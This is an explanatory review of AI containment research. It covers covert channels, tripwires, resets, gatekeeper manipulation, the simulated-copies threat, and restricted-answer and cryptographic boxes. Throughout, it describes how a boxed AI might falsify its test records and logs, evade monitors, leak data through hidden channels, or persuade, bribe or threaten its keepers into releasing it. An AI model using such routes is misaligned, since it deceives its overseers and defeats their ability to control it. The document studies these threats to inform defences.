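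Suppose an AI changes the file that records its own test scores, and sends out only the score report its developers asked for. The developers read the report, conclude that the AI is safe and connect it to the internet. The false result has led them to release the AI, even though it never broke out of the box. In their 2017 guidelines, the same three researchers used "containment" for all the barriers that prevent this kind of interference, including those that stop an AI from falsifying tests, disabling monitors, leaving dormant copies in hardware or reaching the internet.

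The guidelines base their expectation of interference on the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also tend to pursue self-preservation, self-improvement and more resources, because these help with most goals. Scoring well on tests also helps with most goals, since developers give more freedom to systems that pass. The thesis is contested, but the guidelines argue that it is useful even if false, because it provides something like an upper bound on how hard containment could be. Such a bound is useful for deciding how strong containment should be, but it doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to interfere.

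The 2016 paper also points out that testing an AI of human-level or greater intelligence may not be safe. A smaller test to check whether the main one is safe may be unsafe for the same reason, so developers have to decide how strong the confinement should be before they know what the AI can do.

### What a container must guarantee

Babcock's slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem* describe a container as a computing environment that enforces seven properties.

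The container must run only the code its operators want, in the places they want. An AI can break this rule through its output. Terminal programs process control codes in the text they display, which change colours or move the cursor, and the slides list flaws in these programs that let displayed text run commands on the reader's computer. The text terminal, the simplest legitimate channel in an AI box, can therefore be used to attack the reader's computer as well as the reader. A flaw in a common image library created a similar danger for pictures.

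A confined AI must have no unexpected channels in or out. The slides cite GSMem, a 2015 demonstration in which a program sent a signal without needing a radio transmitter. It used the computer's memory in a pattern that produced radio interference, which a reprogrammed mobile phone picked up.

Log files and debugging information must be accurate, because developers rely on them to investigate odd behaviour. An AI that could edit them could remove the evidence.

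The container also needs reliable tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. A *semantic* tripwire checks the content of the AI's thoughts, for example for a plan to deceive its developers. A *technical* tripwire checks for signs that don't depend on what those thoughts mean, such as a change in the program's own code. In 2017 Babcock and his colleagues considered it too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms a future AGI would use. They recommended work on technical tripwires and on keeping both kinds out of the memory the AI can read, so it could not study them. Developers can defeat either kind by ignoring or disabling an alarm that seems to go off too often.

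Execution must be reproducible, meaning that the same program with the same inputs behaves the same way each time. Many AI programs use random numbers, so developers have to record the random number generator's starting value, or seed, along with the inputs and the software version. Rerunning a suspicious episode exactly lets them examine it in detail. Without that, they may mistake a single instance of misbehavior for a glitch.

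A secure reset must return the whole system to a known state, and restarting the computer may not be enough. The slides describe malware that survived a restart inside a graphics processor, and other malware that hid in the built-in software of USB devices or hard disks and reinfected the computer after its owner cleaned it.

The last property is test isolation, which keeps one test from affecting another. If an AI leaves a file behind after an arithmetic test and finds it during an honesty test, the second result may reflect what the AI learned in the first test.

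An air gap provides only part of this list. It closes the network channel and prevents the AI from running code on distant computers. It does not stop radio signals and, according to the 2017 guidelines, does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware inside the room. An AI on a disconnected machine could still falsify a log or hide in a disk controller. Babcock also expected developers to keep their experiments on networked computers to get their work done. He thought the likely compromise would be routers that restrict where the AI can send and receive messages.

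### The channels and the cost of closing them

The table lists the main paths into and out of an AI box, most of which appear in the 2016 and 2017 work. It also lists the drawbacks of closing each path, which explain why developers would be tempted to leave it open.

| Channel | Direction | What it can carry | How to narrow or close it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Out | Anything the AI can express in words | Accept only short answers from a fixed list | Users lose explanations, designs and unexpected ideas |
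| Logs and metrics | Out | Messages in error text, or a pattern in a graph of power use | Show staff only fixed codes and coarse totals | Developers find faults more slowly |
| Images | Out | Hidden messages, or a file that exploits a flaw in the viewer | Add noise, redraw the image in a simple format, or allow none | Users lose detail or the whole picture |
| Memory kept between runs | From one run to the next | Facts about staff, or progress on an escape | Restore a saved state and check the hardware | The AI cannot build on earlier work |
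| Training data and facts about staff | In | Psychology, security manuals, personal details | Filter the data or use a virtual world | The AI knows less about the problems people want solved |
| Physical emissions | Out | Signals in radio waves, fan noise or power draw | Use shielding, distance and steady workloads | The operator pays for special rooms and wasted computing |
| Network links | Both | Commands, stolen data, copies of the AI | Use an air gap, or routers with a short list of permitted destinations | Staff lose remote access and must move files by hand |

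Outputs differ enormously in how much information they can carry. If an AI can change one bit per pixel unnoticed in an image of one million pixels, it can hide a million bits there, enough for about 125,000 characters of plain text, or some 20,000 words. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Adding noise to the image reduces its capacity, but a patient sender can still get a message through, as with Lampson's system load. A commenter on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* says more generally that any channel with redundancy, meaning room for more symbols than the message needs, can carry a covert channel.

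The danger of a channel depends on whether someone or something receives the message, as well as on the channel's capacity. Text hidden in an image is useful to an AI that has an accomplice, or that expects another program, perhaps a later copy of itself, to read the file. It can't persuade a member of staff who doesn't see it.

Babcock's slides propose rules for deciding who may look at which output. Information that the AI controls less directly is safer, so a count of the hours it ran is safer than an essay it wrote. Output is also safer if the AI produced it while pursuing a known objective unrelated to persuasion. Publishing an output is much riskier than showing it to developers, because a wider audience includes more people who don't know what to look out for. The guidelines add that the action that releases an AI, such as plugging in a cable, may look harmless to a non-expert.

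These rules can conflict with the demand for accurate logs. After a tripwire goes off, investigators want to know exactly what the AI was doing. If it was writing a message to manipulate them, they would read that message in a complete log. According to the guidelines, intrusion alarms might need to censor details of what happened. One compromise is to store the full record but let few people see it, though the people with the most authority over the box would then see the most persuasive material.

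### Resetting the AI between questions

An AI that talks to the same gatekeeper every day learns which arguments interest them, when they are tired and what they want. If the operators restore the AI to a saved state after each question, it loses this knowledge. Vinge's fast prisoner could think for years between replies, but with these resets it could never use one reply to improve its next message.

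The reset has to be complete. If ten bits survive, one run can pass on to the next which of 1,024 approaches to try. Those bits could survive in a disk's software or, more simply, in the operators' questions, as when a user pastes yesterday's answer into today's question. The operators also remember earlier sessions, so an AI that influences them a little each time can have a cumulative effect even though it can't observe its progress.

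Resets also help researchers, who can put the same question to the same saved state many times, change one detail and see what difference it makes. The AI can't know for certain whether it has been asked before, unless something in the question reveals this.

How much a reset disrupts the work depends on the job. It hardly matters for a system that checks separate proofs, but it would ruin a research project that lasts for months, because the AI would have to reread its notes at the start of every session. Those notes would serve as memory. The operators could inspect them more easily than the inside of the AI, but might not understand all of them.

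### Virtual worlds and the problem of teaching values

The 2017 guidelines describe two levels of confinement in a virtual world. At the more practical level, the AI can observe and act only in a simulated or mathematically well-defined environment that contains as few clues as possible about the outside. The AI program runs separately on an ordinary computer. The guidelines suggest that DeepMind's system for playing Atari games arguably worked this way, because its world was the game, which contained no information indicating that the system was software in a laboratory.

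In the stronger version, all of the AI's computation also happens inside the virtual world, and a mathematical proof guarantees that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. Babcock and his colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain such a proof. Chalmers had already noted that simulating a whole physical world, including the brains of its inhabitants, takes a huge amount of computing. Running the minds separately from the simulated physics takes less, but it makes it harder for the inhabitants to find and improve their own "brains", so he thought the designers would have to give them some special access to their own thought processes.

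Designers can nest one virtual world inside another, so that an AI that escapes the inner one is still inside a simulation and the operators have another chance to notice the escape. But the simulations all run on the same physical machine, and a hardware flaw could let the AI bypass them all at once.

Withholding information resembles "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. Security engineers distrust this approach because outsiders can usually find out. The guidelines argue that a container is different because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. That was a reasonable description of an Atari player, but it fits a language model poorly because the model has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing before anyone asks it a question. Its operators can still hide the layout of their facility, but not the existence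 and general psychology of humans. The guidelines acknowledge that even without documents, an AI that can run experiments may work out a good deal about its surroundings.

Withholding facts about people also conflicts with value learning, another part of AI safety, in which an AI learns what people value and promotes it. Babcock and his colleagues saw containment as a temporary tool for developing AI that would not need it, and value learning is one way to develop such AI. It requires information about people's preferences, including what they say they want and what they choose in practice. The same information is useful for manipulating them. For example, an AI that knows how much a researcher cares about a sick parent can more easily respect that concern or exploit it.

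The guidelines suggest that some subset of information about human preferences might be enough to teach an AI values but not enough to let it manipulate people. For example, developers could provide broad judgements about fairness from thousands of anonymous people and leave out everything about the staff. This would make it harder for the AI to tailor a message to a particular gatekeeper, but it could still make general appeals to fairness or compassion, because those are the values it is supposed to learn. Babcock and his colleagues concluded that value learning would make secrecy less protective, so a container would need stronger measures of other kinds.

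### Light, medium and heavy containment

The guidelines divide containment into three levels according to how much inconvenience developers will accept.

Light containment is cheap and convenient enough for a group that doesn't expect to create a dangerous AI. It includes network firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Its main purpose is to hold a system with abilities its developers didn't expect, at least until they notice them. According to Babcock's slides, such a group will use the containment software "as long as it doesn't get in the way".

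Medium containment suits developers who know they may be dealing with human-level AI. They accept modest costs, as long as the total stays within the same order of magnitude. They might stop the AI from accumulating information about them between runs, buy specialised hardware, or have independent supervisors, trained with varied drills, watch in real time. They might also run the program under instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates the processor one instruction at a time. This gives the operators close control but slows the program considerably.

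Heavy containment is for an AI that may be able to exploit any weakness that is possible in theory, so designers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around the containment. They might restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers or put its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. They might also use homomorphic encryption and keep the key elsewhere. This encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so the intermediate steps are meaningless to anyone without the key.

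Theory matters at this level because experiments in which people fail to break out of a container don't establish what something more intelligent could do. Babcock and his colleagues looked at the major virtualisation and sandboxing products and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Graphics processors, on which most AI programs depend, made containment harder because they work poorly with virtual machines and need privileged access to the hardware. A former developer quoted in the slides said that a driver, the software that operates such a chip, contained millions of lines of code.

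For all three levels, they proposed defence in depth, with several different barriers arranged so that the AI must break the inner ones before it can reach the outer ones. If three barriers each had a one in ten chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. Real barriers may share a flaw, and a user's mistake can undo several at once, so the true figure would be higher. Intrusion alarms add protection by ensuring that a failed attempt has consequences for the AI. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) later combined the known boxing ideas into a single layered design modelled on nuclear safety engineering. Turchin still regarded confinement as a low-quality solution by itself, but thought it could stop some treacherous AIs when used alongside other measures.

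The 2017 guidelines recommended combining existing tools into a prototype but did not provide a finished design. They warned that each tool would need careful adaptation, especially for an AI spread across many connected computers. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for software and hardware to isolate malicious AI, describes itself as the first work to explain AI confinement at a fine-grained systems level. The earlier papers had discussed sandboxes and virtual machines, so the claim holds only for the level of detail. *Guillotine* also distinguishes confining an AI from stopping people from stealing a model. A facility designed mainly to prevent theft may have weak defences against the model itself.

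Babcock and his colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment. If two companies are racing to build the same kind of AI and one seals its system so tightly that each experiment takes ten times as long, that company will fall behind and its less careful rival will build the first powerful AI. Developers might accept medium containment because they could still compete. Even then, Babcock's team warned, researchers who find a container too awkward may disable an important protection to finish their work, so a box that is stronger in theory can be less secure in practice.

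This argument is about incentives, and its strength depends on how much containment costs and who pays for it. A company could reserve heavy containment for a short period of testing before wider use, which would cost far less than doing all its research under containment. Governments could require the same precautions of every competitor, or the competitors could agree on them. Without such a rule or agreement, each developer has to choose its own level of containment, partly by guessing how capable its AI is before testing it.

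## The argument that people are the weakest channel (2012–2017)

Heavy containment can shield the hardware and cut the network, but somebody still has to read what the AI produces. Engineers can repair a flaw in a sandbox once they know about it. They have no comparable way to repair a reader who is open to flattery or fear. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and considered the weaknesses of the people who would talk to it. Bostrom, a philosopher, returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Babcock and his colleagues gave it a section of *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Put together, their argument has four premises:

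1. A useful box must send output to somebody.
2. That person, or somebody that person can reach, is able to widen the AI's access.
3. People sometimes give way to persuasion, deception or pressure.
4. A more capable AI is better at all three.

It follows that a box is no stronger than the people around it, however good its machinery.

The premise about output is the hardest to deny. Chalmers had already argued that people can learn from a sealed AI only by letting information out. Bostrom's examples of such information were the machine's power consumption and the traces it leaves after a shutdown. An AI that expected to be observed could malfunction in whatever way made people most likely to switch it back on.

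Bostrom expected the programmers to be the gatekeepers while they developed the AI, with its owner perhaps taking over once it was in use. "Human beings are not secure systems", he wrote, especially not against a superintelligent persuader. He listed six "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, including social manipulation, hacking and technology research. An AI that lacked one of them might use the others to acquire it.

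The argument puts an upper limit on a box's security, but it does not predict that the AI will get out. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports that he thinks it eventually would. In his chapter on control, Bostrom is more conditional, writing that boxing has failed *if* the AI persuades or tricks a gatekeeper. He recommends physical confinement as a cheap extra precaution that is unlikely to make matters worse. The argument also does not prove that people are always the weakest part. An AI good at hacking and bad at conversation might exploit the flaws in sandboxing products instead of trying to persuade the staff, though fixing those flaws would not make the staff harder to persuade.

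The premises also leave out motive, since an AI that could talk its way out might not want to. Bostrom described a way to give it a reason to stay, using "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that the AI values for their own sake. Its keepers hand out tokens while it cooperates and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The first token provides 99 per cent of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on. Suppose that defying its keepers raises the AI's risk of losing the next token from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Defiance then reduces its expected satisfaction by about 1 per cent of the possible total. All the later tokens together provide only 1 per cent, and the AI would get nearly all of that by cooperating, so it would expect to lose more than it could gain by trying to escape.

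Bostrom doubted that rewarding an AI with tokens would reliably make it cooperate. The AI might not trust people to keep giving it tokens, and the scheme depends on the keepers being able to tell whether the AI's work serves their interests. If the AI can deceive them about that, it can collect tokens without cooperating.

### Four ways to use people

A boxed AI can use people in at least four ways, and only one of them requires anybody to decide to release it.

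The gatekeeper may release the AI knowingly. For example, an AI might convince its supervisor during an epidemic that it could save thousands of lives with live hospital data. The supervisor then connects it to the network, knowing that this breaks the rules. The role-play games of 2002 tested only this kind of release. In Bostrom's outline of how an AI might take over the world, an AI on an isolated computer persuades its gatekeeper to give it access to an internet port. The AI might also offer the gatekeeper wealth or power, as the AI Alignment Forum entry on boxing suggests. An AI with strong technical or economic abilities could make better offers and stronger threats.

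Somebody may also release the AI by doing something that looks harmless. For example, a technician who knows nothing about containment might see an error message and plug in a laptop with a wireless connection to look for the fault. According to the guidelines, nobody had explored by 2017 how an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

People may carry out an AI's harmful design while the AI stays contained. For example, engineers might ask the AI for a better control system for power stations, inspect the plans and install it across a country, only for a function that none of them recognised to shut the stations down later. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably not need robot arms, since "a single pair of helping human hands" would do and an ordinary screen would be enough to recruit them. He discussed Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI that already has internet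 access pays, blackmails or fools a stranger into assembling something whose purpose the stranger doesn't understand. He noted that recruiting such a person takes only human-level skill.

Finally, the AI's answers may steer people's decisions over months or years, even if no one releases it. An oracle that advises a government on research could slightly favour, in every report, the projects most likely to produce more powerful AI. Each recommendation might be defensible by itself. The AI could do this without a hostile plan. Bostrom pointed out that an oracle whose goal is to be as accurate as possible over all the questions it will ever receive has an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones. He suggested giving the oracle the goal of answering a single question and then shutting down, after which the operators would reset it for the next question.

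Yampolskiy's definition of confinement forbids any exchange of information that the confinement authority has not authorised. It deals well with the first two cases. The technician's laptop is an escape because it opens a connection that nobody approved. A knowing release is also an escape, provided that the facility does not count a persuaded gatekeeper's consent as authorisation.

The definition is less useful for the power stations. The engineers asked for a design and received one over the channel meant for it. An inspector could call the hidden function an unauthorised message, but only after finding it, and a design can also be harmful by mistake, without a hidden function. The definition fits the advice to the government even less well, because the authority approved every answer and the harm lies in their combined effect. A facility could therefore keep a perfect record of containment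 while the AI gained influence over the people it advised. To detect that, somebody would have to compare the decisions people made with the AI's help with those they would have made without it.

### A threat against simulated copies

An AI could threaten a gatekeeper as well as bribe him, as in Armstrong's 2010 thought experiment "The AI in a box boxes you". A gatekeeper named Dave has listened to the AI for twenty seconds and is about to leave. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. Every copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and the AI will torture only those that refuse to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

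Philosophers had already debated the idea behind this threat. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagined a villain who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that the villain should consider himself equally likely to be either, because both have the same experiences, and that he ought to surrender. If Dave reasons this way about three million copies, he will put his chance of being the original at one in 3,000,001.

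Some readers replied that the AI has not made any copies of Dave yet, because it is still waiting for his answer. This doesn't prove that Dave is not a copy, since a copy would also see an AI waiting for an answer.

A stronger objection is that the threat would require too much computing power. Three million copies suffering for a thousand years each would add up to three billion years of experience. A computer just fast enough to run one human mind at normal speed would need three billion years to simulate this, and would have to be about 26 trillion times faster to finish in an hour. The AI would also have to reconstruct Dave's mind from a short conversation on a text terminal. Neither difficulty rules out the threat completely. The AI could promise to carry it out later, using computers it would control if it escaped by other means. An inaccurate copy might also work, because a simulated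 gatekeeper with invented memories would have no real ones to compare them with.

Dave can also ask what the AI would gain by carrying out its threat. Once he has refused, torturing the copies would use computing time and change nothing. He can't see inside the machine, so it could just claim to be torturing them. Armstrong asked readers to consider a variation in which the AI's design makes it trustworthy. Dave could not then dismiss the threat as a bluff, but he would know that the machine was willing to torture millions of people, which is a strong reason to keep it away from everybody else.

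Yudkowsky answered that he always presses the reset button in situations like this. An AI that could simulate him well would know this and see no point in making the threat or carrying it out. His policy therefore works best against AIs that predict people accurately, which are also the AIs whose threats are most credible. But the AI might also commit to carrying out its threats whatever its victims have resolved. Each side would then be counting on the other to give way, and participants in the discussion did not agree on a theory of who should win. One practical advantage for the gatekeeper is that they can refuse to read any proof that the AI has made this commitment.

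One reader raised a worry about the same thought experiment that seems more serious than the threat. An AI that could run accurate copies of its gatekeeper could try arguments on them until it found one that worked, then send only that one, without needing to frighten anybody. Vinge's fast prisoner, by contrast, could learn how its masters reacted only by sending a message and waiting. Wiping the AI's memory after each answer would not help, because it would have rehearsed before answering. Unlike the threat, this method depends on the copies being accurate, so withholding personal information about the staff would provide some protection.

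### Taking away the power to release

The threat assumes that Dave can open the box by himself. If the facility has no release button, and the person at the terminal has neither the keys nor the passwords needed to change the equipment, the AI gains nothing directly by winning that person over. These restrictions work well against knowing release, but the person at the terminal may still be able to widen the AI's access through other people. They may know, or be able to write to, someone who installed the equipment or can alter it.

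The owner is particularly hard to exclude. Bostrom described an ordinary principal–agent problem, a conflict of interest between the owner who pays for an AI and the developers who build it. A developer might widen the AI's access for personal reasons, against the owner's wishes. The owner might also order wider access against the developers' advice, because an unrestricted AI would earn more. Bostrom thought standard management techniques could deal with such conflicts among people, unless a project in a close race skimped on those techniques. An AI that wanted to be released could make either step easier by giving each side good reasons for what it already wanted to do.

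A committee makes the AI's task harder because it has to persuade several people. How much harder depends on how the members decide. If they judge separately, the AI needs an argument that works on all of them, or a different one for each. If they usually follow a respected colleague, persuading that colleague may be enough. The facility could also appoint members who never read the AI's output, so that it can't persuade them directly, but they would know only what the readers tell them. A reader who sincerely believes the AI should go free will argue its case well, and the other members may trust a colleague more than they would a machine.

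A committee that meets only to consider release has no say over harmful designs or misleading advice, whatever its voting rules. If it reviewed those too, its members would have to judge work that people gave the AI because they could not do it themselves. Committees also do not help with the technician's laptop, because nobody would think to consult them about it. Locked rooms and a ban on personal equipment would help more.

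All these arrangements protect only the facility that adopts them. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13*, online reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, objected to discussions of what "we" would do with a dangerous AI. The commenter's reason was that rival states, and even rival agencies within one government, keep secrets from one another and are not equally careful.

Some reviewers thought the difficulty was exaggerated because people can always switch an AI off. Brian Clegg, quoted in the same notes, wanted more thought given to cutting the power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. The writer Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they regretted, as they correct other mistakes. These are reasonable answers to an obvious escape attempt by an AI still running in one building, but they require somebody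 to notice the problem and decide to act. A gatekeeper who believes the AI is saving lives will not switch it off, and a government that has followed the AI's advice for years may see nothing to correct. Cutting the power also comes too late if the harmful design is already in use outside.

### Fewer people, better chosen

Most research on human error in computer security concerns laypeople or employees across a large company. Only a few people need to interact directly with a boxed AI, so its operators can screen and train each of them carefully. The guidelines describe this as an advantage. It weakens the premise that people give in, at least for those few. Screening might exclude applicants with large debts or those who believe the AI deserves its freedom, since Babcock's team thought an employee might release it for ideological reasons. Training could teach staff to recognise flattery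 and false emergencies, and to report any appeal they found convincing.

The guidelines also warn that the few people chosen could face "extremely clever trickery". High stakes put them under stress, which makes mistakes more likely, and a laboratory with a working system is likely to attract spies. The staff can practise only against human tricksters or AI systems already considered safe for such tests, which might not prepare them for a more capable system.

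A small staff also concentrates the exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty people talk to the AI, that any one of them can open the box, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of giving way during a year. The chance that at least one gives way is about 18 per cent. With four people it falls to about 4 per cent, but only if each still does the same amount of talking. If four people take over the work of twenty, each has five times the exposure, and if the risk grows in proportion, the chance of a release returns to about 18 per cent. Under these assumptions, reducing the number of staff does not by itself lower the risk. It has to be lowered by choosing and training people better, or by asking the AI fewer questions.

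Requiring two people to agree makes a larger difference. The chance that at least two give way in the year is about 1.7 per cent for the staff of twenty, and about 1.3 per cent for the four who share the whole workload. These figures assume that people give way independently of one another. But an argument that works on one careful, well-trained employee may work on the next, especially if the facility chose both for the same qualities. Hiring people with different backgrounds and temperaments would make the assumption somewhat more realistic.

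People who study an AI to make it safer also give it more chances to manipulate someone. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022) treats manipulation of these researchers as probably the most important way a partly aligned AI could escape too early. The paper was written in a training programme for researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each extra researcher, or each tool for examining the AI's inner workings, opens another channel between the AI and the people studying it, and the expected harm may exceed the scientific benefit.

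The comparison depends on how much harm an escape would do. If an escape would do a million times as much harm as one research finding does good, a tool that adds a one-in-100,000 chance of escape must produce at least ten findings to justify its use. But a tool that reveals a plan to manipulate the staff also reduces the chance of escape, possibly by more than the new channel adds. Without any such tools, the gatekeepers would have only the AI's own account of what it was doing.

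### Promises and a ban on conversation

A gatekeeper could resolve in advance never to release the AI, whatever it says. Like screening, this challenges the premise that people give way. The role-play games suggest that private resolve is unreliable, because some gatekeepers who firmly refused at first had changed their minds by the end of the session. A commitment is more reliable if the person who made it can't undo it. The facility could give the keys to people who never read the output, or install a mechanism that shuts the system down whenever the AI asks for wider access. The mechanism would have to recognise the request, which could be difficult if the AI asked indirectly.

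A gatekeeper who commits to ignoring every argument must ignore the good ones too. If a benevolent AI warned of a disaster that it could prevent only from outside, the gatekeeper would refuse to release it, and people would die. Supporters of commitment can accept this because the gatekeeper cannot reliably tell a true warning from a false one. The harm depends on how often true warnings occur, and some of it is avoidable, since other people could investigate the warning and act on it while the AI stayed contained.

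Neither promises nor automatic shutdown would stop the technician from connecting the laptop or the engineers from installing the control system. They do not believe they are releasing anything, so they have no reason to think of their promises.

A ban on open-ended conversation goes further. In the slides for his talk on containment, Babcock wrote that a superintelligence should do at least as well as the human players who had won the role-play game, "if it can have a conversation with a human". Without a conversation, the AI cannot build a friendship or learn from the gatekeeper's replies. The ban reduces the output that the argument's first premise requires and makes persuasion harder without relying on anyone's strength of character. But it also rules out the explanations and follow-up questions that make an oracle useful.

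A ban on conversation still permits single messages. Bostrom thought a plain text terminal would make manipulation slightly harder because it excludes emotive sounds and images, but he warned that an AI with a great talent for manipulation might not need many bits. An AI can send a design for a control system in one message, and engineers may use it because it works well in tests. Limiting the AI to short answers from a fixed list would exclude most designs, but it would also remove most of the AI's usefulness. Even with short answers, the AI can steer a long series of decisions if people keep asking it questions.

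### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The remaining premise is that a more capable AI is more persuasive. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of reading-group notes, reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Davis was discussing power in general, but his objection applies well to persuasion, which depends heavily on the listener. People can read only so fast, may not want anything the AI has to offer, and can leave the room. For any gatekeeper on a given day, there is a best message the AI could send. An AI clever enough to find that message could not improve on it with more intelligence, and even that message may fail.

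If the limit on persuasive ability is near the level of a skilled human persuader, the most alarming versions of the argument are wrong. A superintelligence would have no special power over a determined person, and the record of human guards and fraudsters would be a fair guide to the danger. Researchers have since measured how persuasive real AI systems are, though the people in those studies were not acting as guards.

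Gatekeepers would be at risk even if there were a low limit on how persuasive an AI could be. Human fraudsters regularly obtain passwords and payments from employees trained to resist them. An AI only as good as the best fraudsters could keep trying without getting tired, and the facility would have to withstand every attempt. The first three premises are therefore enough to show that a box depends on its people. The premise about capability helps predict whether staff who have held out against one system will hold out against the next.

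A limit on how persuasive an AI can become would also do little to stop it from deceiving people through its technical work. The engineers install the control system because they have checked it and found nothing wrong. Their safety depends on how thoroughly they can check it, and a more capable AI could produce designs that are harder to check even if it were no better at talking to people.

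## Restricting what an AI may answer: designs and formal limits (2010–2021)

If designers can't rely on a gatekeeper to resist a persuasive message, they can try to leave the AI too little room to write one. An AI that may only answer yes or no cannot befriend its reader or argue for its release. Between 2010 and 2021, several researchers developed designs that restrict answers in this way. Other researchers let the AI write at greater length but tried to remove its reasons for manipulating the reader.

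### Counting the possible messages

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences. They carry 20 bits, enough for the AI to spell any four letters. If the AI may also answer "undetermined", there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. These carry just under 32 bits, enough for six letters.

A typed conversation can carry over a thousand times as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers. Suppose the person playing the AI in a two-hour role-play game types 40 words a minute without a break, at six characters a word including the space. That comes to 4,800 words, or 28,800 characters. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one to one and a half bits, so the messages carry roughly 29,000 to 43,000 bits. A machine could send text as fast as the gatekeeper reads it, perhaps 240 words a minute, which would multiply the total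 by six.

These figures cover only the words of each answer, but a gatekeeper can also see when the answer arrives. If the AI can choose which second of a minute an answer appears in, the delay carries almost six more bits. Twenty answers then carry about 138 bits instead of 20. The operators can close this channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time, much as Lampson's supervisor would make every job appear to take ten seconds.

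A channel's capacity limits how many different messages the AI can send, but not how much any one of them matters. Suppose engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe and intend to build it if the AI answers yes. A false "yes" takes one bit and could cause a disaster. Schroeder de Witt made a similar point about leaks, where one well-chosen bit can reveal the most damaging fact in a file. A narrow channel stops the AI from proposing plans of its own, but it can still choose among the plans its questioners have prepared.

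### Questions that people could answer themselves

In 2012, Yampolskiy proposed a protocol that restricts both the form of an AI's answers and the choice of questions. It ranks ways of communicating with the AI by how tightly they restrict inputs and outputs. As *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* summarises it, operators should start at a highly restrictive level and move gradually to less restrictive ones. Single yes-or-no answers would rank as much more restrictive than free conversation.

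It is hard to know when to move down to a wider channel. A long series of good answers doesn't show that doing so is safe, because an AI that wanted a wider channel would also give good answers while it waited for one. Operators who have benefited from the first few bits will want more, and each small relaxation may look reasonable by itself.

Yampolskiy's "safe questions" are ones that a person could answer without the AI, given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each takes three years to develop and test. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. The AI names the one to try first, which takes a single bit. A group of experts can review each question beforehand to make sure it is safe.

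In this example, a lie can do only limited harm. If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who chooses by coin toss needs four and a half years on average. An honest AI that knows the answer reduces this to three years, and a hostile one increases it to six, the same as after an unlucky coin toss.

That comparison is less reassuring for a long series of questions. Twenty coin tosses would send a research programme down one of about a million paths, and would be very unlikely to pick a single disastrous one. An AI that answers all twenty questions can choose that path deliberately. The experts would therefore have to judge whether every combination of answers is acceptable, which is much harder than reviewing the questions one at a time.

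Yampolskiy also wanted all contact with the AI to go through simple programs that had no means of releasing it. The gatekeeper then cannot open the box during a session, though an AI might find a flaw in even a simple program. He considered the protocol secure against leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked. Because the protocol allows only questions that people could answer themselves, its value is mainly in saving time. It excludes the questions people most need help with, whose answers they cannot find or check.

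### A box made of encryption

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a different kind of box in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). An automatic test would examine the AI's answer before any person saw it, and encryption would prevent the AI from affecting anything else in the meantime.

The design depends on homomorphic encryption, which heavy containment might also use. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a "fully" homomorphic scheme, which allows any computation on encrypted data and keeps the result encrypted.

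In Christiano's box, the operators encrypt the AI's program, along with as much information about the world as it needs, and run the program without decrypting it. The AI produces an encrypted answer, and the operators destroy the AI. They then run the test on the encrypted answer and decrypt only the single bit that shows whether it passed. If it failed, they do nothing more.

A "friendly" AI is one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Christiano wanted to use the box to get a friendly AI from one that was not friendly. The boxed AI would submit a design for a friendly successor. If the design passed, the operators would run the successor in encrypted form too and decrypt only its output.

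The argument for the box is a proof by contradiction. Good encryption makes it practically impossible for anyone without the key to distinguish an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program. If the AI could produce a detectable effect outside the box, such as a pattern of radio waves, an observer could use it to tell the two runs apart, which would break the encryption. So as long as the encryption is secure, the AI can't produce such an effect. This argument covers even channels that nobody has thought of, whereas Lampson needed a complete list of covert channels before he could block them.

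It requires that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) be too hard to solve in practice, and that the operators keep the secret key away from the AI. Christiano noted that computations with the key usually give off radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from it. He suggested doing these computations on a quantum computer or, for a stronger guarantee, shredding the key.

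The automatic test is a more serious weakness. It works well for a problem with one correct answer that a computer can recognise. If a problem has many correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them, and a choice among 1,024 solutions carries ten bits. Testing whether an AI is friendly is much harder than checking the answer to either kind of problem. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the proof methods they had in mind could only help well-meaning programmers preserve their intentions as their AI modified itself. The commenter said that checking a finished AI designed by a hostile superintelligence would require far stronger methods.

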